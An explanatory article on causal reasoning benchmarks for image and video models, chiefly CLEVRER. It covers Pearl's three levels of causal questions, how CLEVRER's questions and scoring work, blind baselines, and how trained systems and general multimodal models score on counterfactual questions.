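# Causal reasoning benchmarks for image and video models: CLEVRER and its successors

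## What makes a question about an image or video causal?

Causal reasoning benchmarks for image and video models test whether a model can work out from pictures why something happened, what will happen next and what would have happened under other conditions. The best known is CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects that appeared in 2019. Its successors use similar questions about richer simulations, filmed footage and still photographs. The models tested are multimodal models, often called vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text.

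The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a benchmark as a "standardised, often quantitative test or metric" for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. In the benchmarks covered here, the task is nearly always visual question answering. The model gets an image or video and a question in words about it, then either picks one of several options or writes its own answer.

### Chance and the blind baseline

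In a clip a few seconds long, ball A rolls across a table and hits ball B, which rolls on and knocks over a cup. A benchmark might ask what made the cup fall and offer four answers. Random guessing gets a quarter of such questions right on average, so the chance level is 25%. When questions differ in their number of options, the chance level is usually an average. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes multimodal models, averages 1/k across questions, where k is the number of options, and sets chance at zero for answers that the model must write itself.

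A model can beat chance without using the video. To check for this, testers give the model the question and the options without the footage, and its score is the blind baseline. These scores vary widely. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of long recordings filmed from the wearer's point of view, the language model Qwen3-8B got 23.8% of 1,017 questions right from the text alone, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. On *VMMU* (2025), a multiple-choice benchmark in Vietnamese, commercial models averaged 51.47% without the images, against a chance level of 25.92%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 64.01%.

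A blind score depends on the model as well as the test, so a near-chance result from one small model is limited evidence that the questions require the image or video. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that blind scores on MMMU, a benchmark that relies heavily on factual knowledge, rise with the size of the language model inside the system. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. They also point out that blind tests miss what a model could learn from patterns in the test itself. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in video, "2" is the right answer to more than half of the counting questions. Training a text-only model on the other questions in the set raised its multiple-choice score from 25.5% to 39.1%.

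Lucky guesses raise both the blind score and the full score, which pushes the ratio between them closer to 1. Suppose a model scores 50% on four-option questions with the video and 40% without it. The plain ratio is 0.8, but subtracting 25 points for chance from each score lowers it to 15/25, or 0.6. *Same Reward, Different Skills* applies this correction to two image benchmarks with similar plain ratios, BLINK (0.83) and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse (0.85). The corrected ratios are 0.27 for BLINK and 0.66 for MathVerse.

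Causal tests need a blind baseline, a model that answers without seeing the image or video, more than most other tests do, because the wording of a causal question can give away its answer. For example, most people would answer no to "Would the cup have fallen if ball A had never been there?" without watching the video.

### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorts questions by the kind of information needed to answer them. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, names three levels and pairs each with an activity. The last column of the table below applies the levels to the balls and the cup.

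| Level | Activity | Pearl's typical question | The question about this scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Seeing | How would seeing X change my belief in Y? | A is rolling towards B. How likely is the cup to fall? |
| 2. Intervention | Doing | What if I do X? | If someone rolls A at half the speed, will the cup fall? |
| 3. Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it X that caused Y? What if I had acted differently? | The cup fell. Would it have fallen if A had come in at half the speed? |

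Level 1 concerns P(y|x), the probability of y among the cases where one observes x. Level 2 concerns P(y|do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets x. The two can differ because a person who sets the speed of a ball overrides whatever would normally have decided it. Level 3 concerns P(y_x|x′,y′), the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. A level 2 question is about rolls of the ball in general, which might happen tomorrow or with a different ball B, while a level 3 question is about one particular roll, with a particular ball B, whose outcome is already known.

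According to Pearl, information from a lower level cannot answer a question from a higher one. Anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer interventional ones, because "what will happen if we double the price?" is the same as asking what would happen had the price been twice what it is. But being able to answer interventional questions is not enough to answer counterfactual ones. For example, doctors who gave patients a drug cannot go back and observe the same patients without it.

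The wording of a question doesn't reliably show its level. "Why did the cup fall?" is a level 3 question, although it sounds like a request to describe the clip. Pearl puts "Was it X that caused Y?" at that level because the answer depends on a comparison with a world where X did not happen. He cites the test that civil courts use, under which the defendant is responsible if the injury would probably not have occurred but for the defendant's action. Without A, the cup would have stayed standing, so by this test A caused the fall. The test has trouble with backups. If a third ball rolls a second behind B, the cup falls with or without A, and the test wrongly implies that A was not the cause. Joseph Halpern and Pearl worked out a more careful definition of an actual cause for such cases, relative to a causal model and a particular context. "What happens next?" changes nothing in the scene and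 can stay at level 1. CLEVRER's four types of question, descriptive, explanatory, predictive and counterfactual, are therefore not in the order of Pearl's levels, whereas *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (Hoang and Hasan, 2026) and *CELLO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) sort their questions about photographs by those levels.

### The scene as a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram of events or variables with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. For the clip, the simplest graph is A hits B → B hits the cup → the cup falls. A structural causal model describes these relationships in more detail. The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics*, by Pearl, Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell, defines it as two sets of variables and a set of functions. Each function gives one variable its value from the values of others, and X is a direct cause of Y if X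 appears in the function for Y. Variables that no function in the model explains are called exogenous, or background, variables. Once these are fixed, the functions determine the values of all the other variables.

Some numbers make this concrete. Let ball A weigh 1 kg and arrive at speed u. Ball B stands still and weighs m kilograms, which nobody can tell from its appearance. If the balls meet head-on and bounce without losing energy, and the table has no friction, then B leaves at speed

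v = 2u / (1 + m).

Suppose the cup falls if B reaches it with a momentum, m × v, of at least 1.5 kg·m/s. The graph now has four arrows: from A's speed to B's speed, from B's mass to B's speed, from B's speed to the cup, and from B's mass to the cup. The graph shows that B's mass matters in two places, but only the equations show how much.

### Computing what would have happened

In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) computes a counterfactual in three steps. Suppose the clip shows A arriving at 3 m/s, B leaving at 2 m/s and the cup falling. The counterfactual question is whether the cup would have fallen if A had arrived at 1.5 m/s.

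1. Abduction: infer the background variables from what happened. Since 2 = 6 / (1 + m), ball B weighs 2 kg.
2. Action: change the one thing that the question changes. Replace u = 3 with u = 1.5 and leave the rest alone, including the mass just inferred.
3. Prediction: run the altered model forward. B now leaves at 1 m/s with a momentum of 2, which is above 1.5, so the cup would still have fallen.

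Pearl describes the first step as explaining the past, the second as changing the course of history as little as possible, and the third as predicting what would follow.

Now take another clip, with a lighter ball B that looks the same.

| | B's speed in the clip | Inferred mass of B | Momentum at the cup | With A at 1.5 m/s instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 2 m/s | 2 kg | 4: cup falls | B at 1 m/s, momentum 2: cup falls |
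| Clip 2 | 4 m/s | 0.5 kg | 2: cup falls | B at 2 m/s, momentum 1: cup stands |

The same one-line description fits both clips: A hit B, B hit the cup, and the cup fell. But the counterfactual answers are opposite, and the only visible clue is how fast B moved off. The answer changes at a mass of 1 kg, at which B would leave at 3 m/s, so a model that misjudges a speed near that value can get the answer wrong even if its causal reasoning is correct.

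The same numbers illustrate the difference between level 2 and level 3. Suppose half of all such balls weigh 2 kg and half weigh 0.5 kg. If someone rolls A at 1.5 m/s towards a B picked at random, the interventional probability that the cup falls is one half. For clip 1 the counterfactual answer is certain, because the clip has revealed B's mass. A viewer who knows only that A came in at 3 m/s and the cup fell has learned nothing about the mass, since either ball topples the cup at that speed. For that viewer, the probability that the cup would have fallen at 1.5 m/s is still one half. In general, Pearl's first step replaces the prior probability of the background variables with their probability given the evidence.

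Abduction tends to be the hard part. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* describes it as an inverse problem and the most computationally intensive of the three steps, because it requires working back from outcomes to the conditions that produced them. An introductory forum post, *What is a Counterfactual*, describes it more simply as prediction run backward. Some counterfactual questions don't require abduction, though. If A had been absent, the cup would have stood whatever B weighed, and a blind model can also answer that question. A question tests abduction only if its answer depends on something the viewer has to infer from this particular clip.

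Simulated video has an advantage over filmed video for questions about what would have happened if something had been different. A physics program can rerun a scene with the same masses but one ball slower or missing, and the rerun gives the correct answer. Filmed events cannot be rerun this way, just as the doctors in Pearl's example cannot treat the same patient twice.

### Why good prediction need not be causal

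Suppose a model is trained on clips in which A always arrives at 1.5 m/s. Heavy balls move off at 1 m/s and topple the cup, while light ones move off at 2 m/s and leave it standing. The model can learn that the cup falls when B is slow and stands when B is fast, which is always correct for these clips. If a hand then slows a light ball from 2 m/s to 1 m/s, this rule predicts a fall, but the ball arrives with a momentum of 0.5 and the cup does not move. The rule worked on the training clips because B's hidden mass determined both its speed and whether the cup fell, which statisticians call confounding. It failed when the hand changed the ball's speed without changing its mass.

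More clips would not have helped. Suppose that on a second table, a hidden string tips the cup a moment after anyone launches A, whether or not B arrives. With the right timing, recordings from the two tables look the same, and one forecasting rule works for both. But if someone catches B halfway, the cup stays up on the first table and falls on the second. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem about this kind of case. As *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains it, for any causal model that answers the level 1 questions, there is another that gives the same answers there but different ones at level 2. The gap between levels 2 and 3 is similar, except in some unusual models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) restates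 the result as holding for "almost all" structural causal models.

Pearl concluded in 2018 that a system that only optimises some property of the observed data stays at level 1, however sophisticated it is, and that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not met before. The theorem supports the first claim, but only for a system that has nothing except observations to go on. Someone who assumes that objects on a table act only by contact, for example, can rule out the string. Current multimodal models also have more than passive observation to learn from, since they train on text full of experiments, explanations and accidents, and on footage of people pushing things over. Causal benchmarks try to test whether that is enough to take them beyond level 1.

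One experiment shows that a model can predict motion accurately and still get the forces behind it wrong. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in many solar systems. Its predictions were accurate, but when they trained it further to output the force on a planet, the forces implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which set out to learn why, compares this to the difference between Kepler's geometric fits and Newton's laws, and notes that the failure persisted with as many as 20 billion tokens (units of training data). The test is indirect, since a network might hold the right law in a form that the extra training did not bring out. Still, a model without a usable law of force can predict where a planet will be next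 month, but it has no basis for predicting where the planet would be if its star had been half as heavy.

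## How does CLEVRER work, and what did it first show?

CLEVRER (Collision Events for Video Representation and Reasoning) came from a group at MIT, IBM, Harvard and Google DeepMind. Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019) argued that most video benchmarks tested pattern recognition on complicated footage and neglected causal structure. To test causal reasoning, they used simple clips of plain solid shapes moving on a white surface. Because the objects are easy to see, a wrong answer is more likely to come from an error in reasoning.

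CLEVRER applies the method of *CLEVR* (2016), a benchmark of still images, to moving objects. CLEVR has 100,000 computer-generated images and nearly a million questions. A program picks a question template, fills in the blanks (such as a colour or a shape) and computes the answer from a complete list of the objects in the image. It then discards questions until the answers within each family of templates occur about equally often, so that a model gains little by learning which answers are common.

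### From simulation to clip

Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, made of metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. That makes 48 kinds of object, and no kind appears twice in the same clip, so "the red rubber sphere" can refer to only one object.

*CLEVRER* uses a physics program to simulate seven seconds of motion for each video. It shows the first five seconds and reserves the last two for questions about the future. Three kinds of event can occur: an object enters the scene, an object leaves it, or two objects collide. Objects sent in at random would often miss one another, so the generator sets up collisions recursively, adding new ones to those it has already arranged. Many videos therefore contain chains of collisions, each leading to the next.

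The simulation also records every object's position and collisions throughout each clip, which provides the answers without human labelling. Of the 20,000 clips, 10,000 are for training, 5,000 for validation (checking a model during development) and 5,000 for the final test.

### Questions and their programs

CLEVRER has 305,280 questions of four types.

| Type | Questions | Share | Form of answer |
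|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 219,918 | 72% | One word |
| Explanatory | 33,811 | 11% | Up to four options |
| Predictive | 14,298 | 5% | Two options |
| Counterfactual | 37,253 | 12% | Up to four options |

Almost three quarters of the questions are about what the clip shows. Clips have less than one predictive question each on average, because little happens in the two seconds after most of them end.

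Each question is worded from a template and comes with a small program that computes its answer. A copy of the counterfactual questions on Hugging Face includes these programs. For the question "Which event will happen if the cylinder is removed?", the program finds the cylinder, checks that there is only one, gets the events from a run of the scene without it, and tests whether the event in the option is among them. The option "The gray sphere and the cube collide" has its own program, which selects the collisions that involve the gray sphere and then, from those, the ones that involve the cube. If the question asks what will *not* happen, the question's program ends by reversing the result.

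The designers use the programs to determine the correct answers, and the programs can also be used to train a model to turn questions into programs. They also show how narrow the counterfactual questions are. The only change these questions involve is removing an object, and none involves changing an object's speed, starting position or weight.

### One scene, four questions

*A Hybrid AI Model Lets It Reason about the World's Physics* (Hao, 2020) described a clip in which a red rubber ball hits a blue rubber cylinder, which then hits a metal cylinder. To fill in the rest, suppose that the metal cylinder is grey and that both cylinders start at rest, one behind the other, in the ball's path. The blue cylinder stops after it hits the grey one. The ball is still rolling slowly towards the blue cylinder when the clip ends, and hits it again in the next two seconds, which the viewer doesn't see.

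The causal graph for this clip has three events: the sphere enters → the sphere hits the blue cylinder → the blue cylinder hits the grey one. An arrow joins two events when the same object takes part in both, one after the other. The sphere links its entrance to the first collision, and the blue cylinder links the first collision to the second.

In CLEVRER, an event is responsible for every event that can be reached from it by following the graph's arrows forward. An object is responsible for an event if it takes part in that event or in any event responsible for that event.

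| Type | Question | Options | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What is the material of the last object to hit the blue cylinder? | (one word) | Metal |
| Explanatory | Which of these is responsible for the collision between the two cylinders? | The presence of the red sphere; the sphere's entrance; the collision of the sphere and the blue cylinder | All three |
| Predictive | What will happen next? | The sphere and the blue cylinder collide; the sphere and the grey cylinder collide | The first |
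| Counterfactual | What will happen without the blue cylinder? | The sphere and the grey cylinder collide | Correct |

The descriptive answer is visible in the video. The explanatory answer requires following the whole chain of events, because the red sphere is responsible for a collision between two other objects. If the question had been about the sphere hitting the blue cylinder, the grey cylinder and the later collision would both have been wrong options. To answer the predictive question, a model has to extend the objects' paths beyond the last frame.

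The counterfactual answer is an event that never happens, either in the clip or in the hidden two seconds. Without the blue cylinder, nothing stops the sphere on its way to the grey one. Only one pair of objects is left, so only one collision is possible. Clips with more objects have longer lists of options.

CLEVRER's rule for responsibility is simple to compute, but it differs from the but-for test that courts use. Suppose the blue cylinder was already sliding towards the grey one when the sphere nudged it from behind. Under CLEVRER's rule, the nudge is still responsible for the cylinders' collision, although they would have collided without it.

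The rule can also miss a cause. Ishay, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Think before You Simulate*, describe a clip in which a purple object hits a cyan one. No arrows connect a blue object to that collision, so under the rule the blue object is not a cause. But without the blue object, a green one would hit the cyan object and push it off course, and the purple one would miss it. An explanatory question and a counterfactual question about this clip would therefore have conflicting answers about whether the blue object mattered. Ishay and colleagues found that such cases are rare in practice. People might not draw the same arrows as the rule, and *CLEVRER-Humans* (2023) replaced it with human judgments of cause.

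### Two measures of accuracy

Descriptive questions have one-word answers, which are scored as right or wrong. The other three types list options, any number of which may be correct, and the model must decide whether each one is correct. Per-option accuracy is the share of options it judges correctly, and per-question accuracy is the share of questions on which it judges every option correctly. If it judges three of a question's four options correctly, it scores 75% per option and 0% per question.

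If a model judges each option correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every option in a four-option question right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

Random answers get half of the options right, but they get a two-option question fully right only a quarter of the time and a four-option question one time in sixteen. On counterfactual questions, they score about 10% per question rather than 6%, because many of these questions have fewer than four options. Ishay and colleagues report that the validation set's 9,333 counterfactual questions have 33,051 options, about 3.5 each.

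A model can score below random guessing per question even if it judges individual options slightly better than chance. A model that answers yes to every option gets roughly half the options right, but it gets a whole question right only in the few cases where every option is correct. This probably explains some odd early results. TbD-net, a network that answers questions about pictures by assembling small modules, got 56.1% of counterfactual options right but only 4.4% of questions.

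The sample predictive questions reproduced in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020) each have two options, exactly one of which is correct. If this holds for all predictive questions, a guesser who knew it could pick one option at random and expect to get 50% of the questions right, twice the rate from guessing separately whether each option is correct.

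Per-question accuracy is also comparable with the original scores only if the questions keep their original format. The copy on Hugging Face turns each question into a multiple-choice question with a single answer. In its opening entries, where several options are correct, it keeps only the last as the answer, so a model that picks another correct option would be marked wrong.

### The first results

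In 2019 Yi and colleagues trained existing question-answering networks on CLEVRER and then tested them. Among the networks that used no extra labels, MAC (V) did best on descriptive questions. It is a video version of MAC, a network designed for still images that works through a question in a series of attention steps, focusing on a different part of the image in each. MAC (V) scored 85.6% on descriptive questions and 13.7% per question on counterfactual ones, where random answers get about 10%.

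The table gives per-question accuracy in percent, as listed by Chen, Mao and colleagues in *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (2021) and by Ishay and colleagues. The second column shows what each model had labels for in training, besides the answers. The last row is Yi and colleagues' own system.

| Model | Extra labels | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
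|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | None | 51.8 | 17.5 | 31.6 | 14.7 |
| TbD-net (V) | Programs | 79.5 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| TVQA+ | Objects | 72.0 | 23.7 | 48.9 | 4.1 |
| MAC (V) | None | 85.6 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| MAC (V+) | Objects | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| NS-DR | Objects, collisions and programs | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |

An average over all questions would have hidden most of this. MAC (V) would score about 65% overall with the full set's mix of questions, because descriptive questions outnumber the rest by more than two to one.

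The gap between 85.6% on descriptive questions and 13.7% on counterfactual ones slightly exaggerates the difference, since a descriptive question has one answer to get right and a counterfactual question can have four. Per-option accuracy removes that effect, but MAC (V) still judged only 54.6% of counterfactual options and 51.0% of predictive options correctly, where random guessing would get 50%. In practice, the network had learned to recognize what was in the clips but almost nothing about what would follow.

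Yi and colleagues concluded that causal reasoning requires understanding how objects move and affect one another, in addition to good perception. The results support this, but part of what looked like a failure of causal reasoning was a failure to keep track of separate objects over time, which the descriptive questions had not exposed. MAC (V+) is the same network as MAC (V), with added information about individual objects and training on labels of their outlines and attributes. Its descriptive score was less than one point higher, but its counterfactual score rose from 13.7% to 25.1% and its predictive score from 16.5% to 42.9%.

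### How NS-DR answers a question

The system in the last row is NS-DR (neuro-symbolic dynamic reasoning). "Neuro-symbolic" means that it uses neural networks for perception and prediction, and ordinary program code for logic. NS-DR has four parts.

- **The video parser** finds the objects in each frame with Mask R-CNN, a standard network for detecting and outlining objects. It records the shape, colour and material of each object and follows its position through the clip.
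- **The dynamics predictor** learns how objects move and push each other. It uses a propagation network, which treats the objects as points in a graph and passes information along the links between them to work out their next positions. To look further ahead, it takes its own predictions as the new starting point and repeats.
- **The question parser** turns the question and each option into programs like the ones above. It is a sequence-to-sequence network, the kind of network that was developed for translating between languages.
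- **The program executor** runs those programs in Python on the output of the other parts. For an explanatory question, it works backwards from the event through its ancestors in the graph. For a predictive or counterfactual question, it fetches the collisions that the dynamics predictor expects.

To work out what would happen without the blue cylinder, NS-DR first lists the three objects and their paths. It then deletes the blue cylinder, uses the dynamics predictor to simulate the sphere and the grey cylinder from the start of the clip, and checks whether they collide. These operations correspond closely to Pearl's three steps for a counterfactual. Estimating the starting positions and speeds from the clip is a simple form of abduction, deleting the cylinder is the action, and simulating the remaining objects is the prediction.

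The other networks had to learn all of this from clips, questions and answers, sometimes with labels as well. NS-DR had more help. Chen, Mao and colleagues point out that its training requires labels for the attributes and outlines of objects and for the time and place of each collision, and its question parser learns from the correct programs. Yi and colleagues called it an oracle model for this reason. A simulation can supply the labels automatically, but people would have to label filmed video by hand. A system by Chen, Mao and colleagues did without the object and collision labels, and learned about objects and collisions from questions, answers and the correct programs. It scored higher than NS-DR on every type of question, by 13 points on predictive questions (82.0% against 68.7%) and by two to five points on the others. Later models have scored well above both.

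### What NS-DR got wrong

NS-DR scored far higher than the networks on every type of causal question, but it got only 42.2% of counterfactual questions fully right. It judged 74.1% of the individual options in those questions correctly. Since the questions average 3.5 options, it would get about 35% of them fully right if its errors were independent (0.741^3.5).

The measured 42.2% is higher, so the errors must be concentrated in some questions. That makes sense, because NS-DR reruns the scene once per question and judges all the options by that rerun. If it gets one path wrong, several options can go wrong together. The concentration is only partial, though. If NS-DR had solved some questions completely and guessed at random on the rest, it would have had to solve 48% of the questions to reach 74.1% per option. With a tenth of the guessed questions coming out fully right, its per-question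 score would have been about 53%. The real system lies between these two cases, often getting a rerun partly right.

The same calculation gives different results for the other types.

| Type | Per option | Average options | Expected per question if errors are independent | Measured per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | 87.6% | 3.6 | 62% | 79.6% |
| Predictive | 82.9% | 2 | 68.7% | 68.7% |
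| Counterfactual | 74.1% | 3.5 | 35% | 42.2% |

Errors show no sign of bunching within predictive questions but bunch strongly within explanatory ones, which fits a system that reasons correctly from a faulty record of the video. If the video parser misses a collision, every option whose answer depends on that link is liable to fail. Ishay and colleagues tested this indirectly by keeping NS-DR's logic and cleaning up the object paths. They filled gaps where one object had hidden another and tracked the top of each object instead of its centre. Explanatory accuracy on the validation set rose from 79.3% to 99.7% per question, so nearly all of the errors had come from perception.

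NS-DR's dynamics predictor was its weak part on questions about the future or about altered scenes. Ishay and colleagues found that about 89% of the predictive errors were collisions it missed. Small position errors also add up from frame to frame, and for counterfactual questions NS-DR re-simulated the clip from the beginning, even when the missing object would not have affected anything until much later.

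This made NS-DR get many easy options wrong. By tracing the causal graph, Ishay and colleagues found that 20,558 of the 33,051 counterfactual options in the validation set (62%) could be answered from the clip alone. For example, if the removed object never affected a collision in the clip, that collision would still happen without it. NS-DR got 75.3% of these options right, little better than its 71.8% on the rest, which did require rerunning the scene without the object. When Ishay and colleagues answered the 20,558 options using the collisions NS-DR had already detected in the clip, accuracy rose to 95.1%.

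Many counterfactual questions require less counterfactual reasoning than their wording suggests. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* reports that in about 47% of them, the removed object had not collided with anything, so removing it changes nothing. About 45% of the remaining questions have the same answers as a descriptive question about which collisions happened in the clip. Removing the object therefore affects the answer in roughly 29% of all counterfactual questions.

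A model still needs some causal reasoning to work out which questions those are. As Ishay and colleagues note, some answer options also concern events after the clip ends, so a model may still have to predict what happens next even when removing the object changes nothing in the clip. But careful observation can account for much of a high score on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, and the 42.2% scored by a system that reran every scene from the start is a poor guide to how hard the questions are.

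The scenes are also simpler than the one with balls A and B, because a model never has to infer a hidden mass from the way an object moves off, as a viewer had to with ball B. In *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023) sort physical properties by whether they become visible in a single frame, as size does, over a stretch of video, as speed does, or only through a collision or other interaction, as hidden mass does. They list the first two kinds for CLEVRER but not the third.

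## How do models score on CLEVRER now, and what helps them?

Newer systems beat NS-DR's 42.2% on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions by margins that vary with the kind of system. The best system trained on CLEVRER gets 90.7% of these questions fully right. GPT-5.5, a general multimodal model not trained specifically for the test, gets 51.3%. An agent that rebuilds each scene in a physics program and reruns it gets 75.2%, even though the general model operating the program is weaker than GPT-5.5. The 90.7% comes from the official test set and the other two scores from 1,000 validation videos, so a difference of a point or two between them would mean little.

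### Systems trained on CLEVRER

The table gives per-question accuracy in percent on the test set, as listed by Ishay and colleagues. They added their own method, CRCG (counterfactual reasoning using a causal graph), to two existing systems, together with better object tracking and a simple physics program.

| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
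| DCL | 90.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 46.5 |
| Aloe | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 |
| ODDN-Aloe | 95.8 | 97.0 | 91.8 | 80.1 |
| VRDP | 93.4 | 91.9 | 91.4 | 84.3 |
| CRCG with NS-DR | 95.6 | 99.8 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| CRCG with VRDP | 96.5 | 98.8 | 92.3 | 90.7 |

DCL, a 2021 system by Chen, Mao and colleagues, learned without labels for objects and collisions. Aloe is a single neural network with no separate simulator. *Predicting Video Slot Attention Queries from Random Slot-Feature Pairs* (2025) describes a version in which one network turns each frame into a set of slots, vectors that each describe an object. Aloe then takes the slots from all the frames, marked with their times, along with the words of the question, and outputs a score for each possible answer. Its 75.6% on counterfactual questions was a large improvement over the 2019 networks without a simulator, which had done little better than guessing.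 This result suggests that a network can learn much of what these questions need from clips and answers alone, if it receives the scene as separate objects.

VRDP instead makes the physics more explicit. It estimates properties such as mass and velocity from the video and feeds them into a differentiable physics engine, a simulator that can also compute how a small change in each property would alter the motion. It then uses this to adjust its estimates until the simulated motion fits the clip. VRDP scores higher than ODDN-Aloe on counterfactual questions and slightly lower on the other types.

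### Simulating only what the removal changes

To answer a counterfactual question about removing an object, VRDP, like NS-DR, simulates the whole scene from the first frame, so small errors can build up. Ishay and colleagues instead use the original video for as long as it remains valid and simulate only the objects that the removal affects.

Their causal graph has a node for each object at each frame in which any collision happens. An arrow runs from each node to the same object's node at the next such frame, and arrows run both ways between the nodes of two objects that collide. When a question removes an object, every node reachable from its nodes along the arrows counts as affected. Each remaining object has to be simulated starting from the frame of its first affected node.

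One of the paper's examples has five objects and three collisions: cyan hits green at frame 30, green hits blue at frame 55, and purple hits cyan at frame 100. If the question removes the blue object, green is affected from frame 55 on. Cyan is not affected, because it hit green before green hit blue, and so purple is not affected either. The method copies the paths of cyan, purple and orange from the video, copies green's path up to frame 55, and simulates green from there. In the simulation, green hits orange at frame 90, which never happens in the video. The method switches an object from its observed path to a simulated one if a simulated object hits it, so it simulates orange from frame 90. Simulating the whole scene from the first frame missed two of the three collisions in the altered scene, including the one between purple and cyan, which removing blue does not affect.

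NS-DR's simulator does not allow this frame-by-frame switching, so Ishay and colleagues used a rougher version, which overrides NS-DR's prediction only where the collisions in the clip determine whether an answer option is correct. On the validation set, this alone raised per-question counterfactual accuracy from 41.6% to 64.6%. Cleaner object paths raised it to 70.8%, and a simple physics program to 75.4%. The program moves each object in a straight line, slows it by friction estimated from its last observed positions, and counts a collision when two objects come close enough.

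VRDP gained less, rising from 84.1% to 88.1%, because its simulator was already good. With the rougher version, it got 97.4% of the settled options right and 94.1% of the others, so simulation lowered its accuracy by only about three points. The improved NS-DR got 97.1% and 82.8%.

Trained systems have little room left to improve on CLEVRER. *Predicting Video Slot Attention Queries from Random Slot-Feature Pairs* notes that its baseline already scored high because the benchmark's objects are simple, which left a better model little to gain. Official test scores have also become harder to get. *Causal-JEPA* (2026), which trains a model on CLEVRER, reports validation scores because the evaluation server was unavailable. It reports using no validation data for training or model selection, but the answers to that set are public, so readers have to take this on trust.

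### Small vision-language models trained on the clips

Training on CLEVRER also works for general models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, trained models with two to three billion parameters to answer CLEVRER questions in short steps, each citing a time span and a box in the picture. The best model judged 87% of answer options correctly on a sample of 1,000 validation questions. With every frame blacked out, its accuracy fell by 37 points, to about the level of guessing.

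They then tested whether the answers depended on the boxes the model cited. Blacking out those boxes overturned 9.7% of correct answers, pooled over five models, while blacking out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames overturned 4.5%. The effect is modest partly because an object hidden in one frame is still visible in the others. When they hid the decisive objects for the whole clip, the extra loss compared with the matching control was about as large as the loss from blacking out everything. These models' high scores therefore depend on the right objects.

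Writing out steps did not improve accuracy, though. A model trained on a mix of CLEVRER and filmed video got 73.9% of options right when it wrote out its steps and 90.6% when it was trained to give only the answers to the same questions. In another comparison, models that wrote steps did better on descriptive questions but worse on predictive and counterfactual ones than a model trained only for right answers. A step that cites a frame and a box can refer only to what the clip shows, but the answers to predictive and counterfactual questions often depend on events that aren't in the clip.

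### General models without training on CLEVRER

The broadest recent comparison comes from a group at Tsinghua University. *Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares general models with the group's own agent, also called Asking the World (ATW), on 1,000 validation videos with 4,280 questions and 14,228 options. The general models' scores match those in an earlier paper from the group, *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), so the two papers amount to one set of measurements. The group was also testing its own systems in both papers.

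The questions are only explanatory, predictive and counterfactual, so the "overall" column below leaves out descriptive questions, the easiest and most common type. Judging by the reported percentages, about 44% of the questions are counterfactual. All figures below are per-question accuracy in percent.

| System | What it received | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
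| Random answers | Nothing | 7.19 | 25.40 | 9.75 | 11.26 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, blind | Text only | 27.00 | 24.68 | 10.07 | 19.21 |
| GPT-4o | 8 frames | 36.76 | 35.64 | 15.57 | 27.29 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Video | 50.32 | 42.71 | 16.63 | 34.32 |
| GLM-4.6V | 8 frames | 39.33 | 63.64 | 24.31 | 36.68 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8 frames | 53.19 | 40.40 | 22.17 | 37.52 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Video | 60.90 | 61.76 | 25.37 | 45.47 |
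| GPT-5.5 | 8 frames | 77.21 | 85.71 | 51.33 | 67.24 |
| PhysMind | Video | 76.97 | 66.96 | 70.58 | 72.55 |
| ATW | Video | 83.87 | 88.60 | 75.16 | 80.82 |

Without seeing the videos, Gemini-3-Flash beat random guessing by eight points overall, and the whole gain came from explanatory questions. On the other two types, including counterfactual questions, it was within a point of guessing. The text may help with explanatory questions because CLEVRER links events through the objects they share, so an option that mentions an object from the question is more likely to be a cause.

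Access to the video raised Gemini-3-Flash's score a good deal on explanatory questions but very little on counterfactual ones, from 10.07% to 16.63%. Most of the other models also scored closer to chance than to the trained systems on counterfactual questions. The exception was GPT-5.5, which beat NS-DR but scored far below CRCG.

Even GPT-5.5, which judged 76.74% of counterfactual options correctly, could have reached that score without working out how the altered scene would unfold. Ishay and colleagues found that 62% of these options can be settled from the collisions in the clip, so a viewer who got all of those right and guessed on the rest would judge about 81% correctly. ATW (90.29%) and PhysMind (88.08%) score higher than that. GPT-5.5 may well do some counterfactual reasoning, but good observation and a sense of which objects a removal could affect would be enough to explain its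 score.

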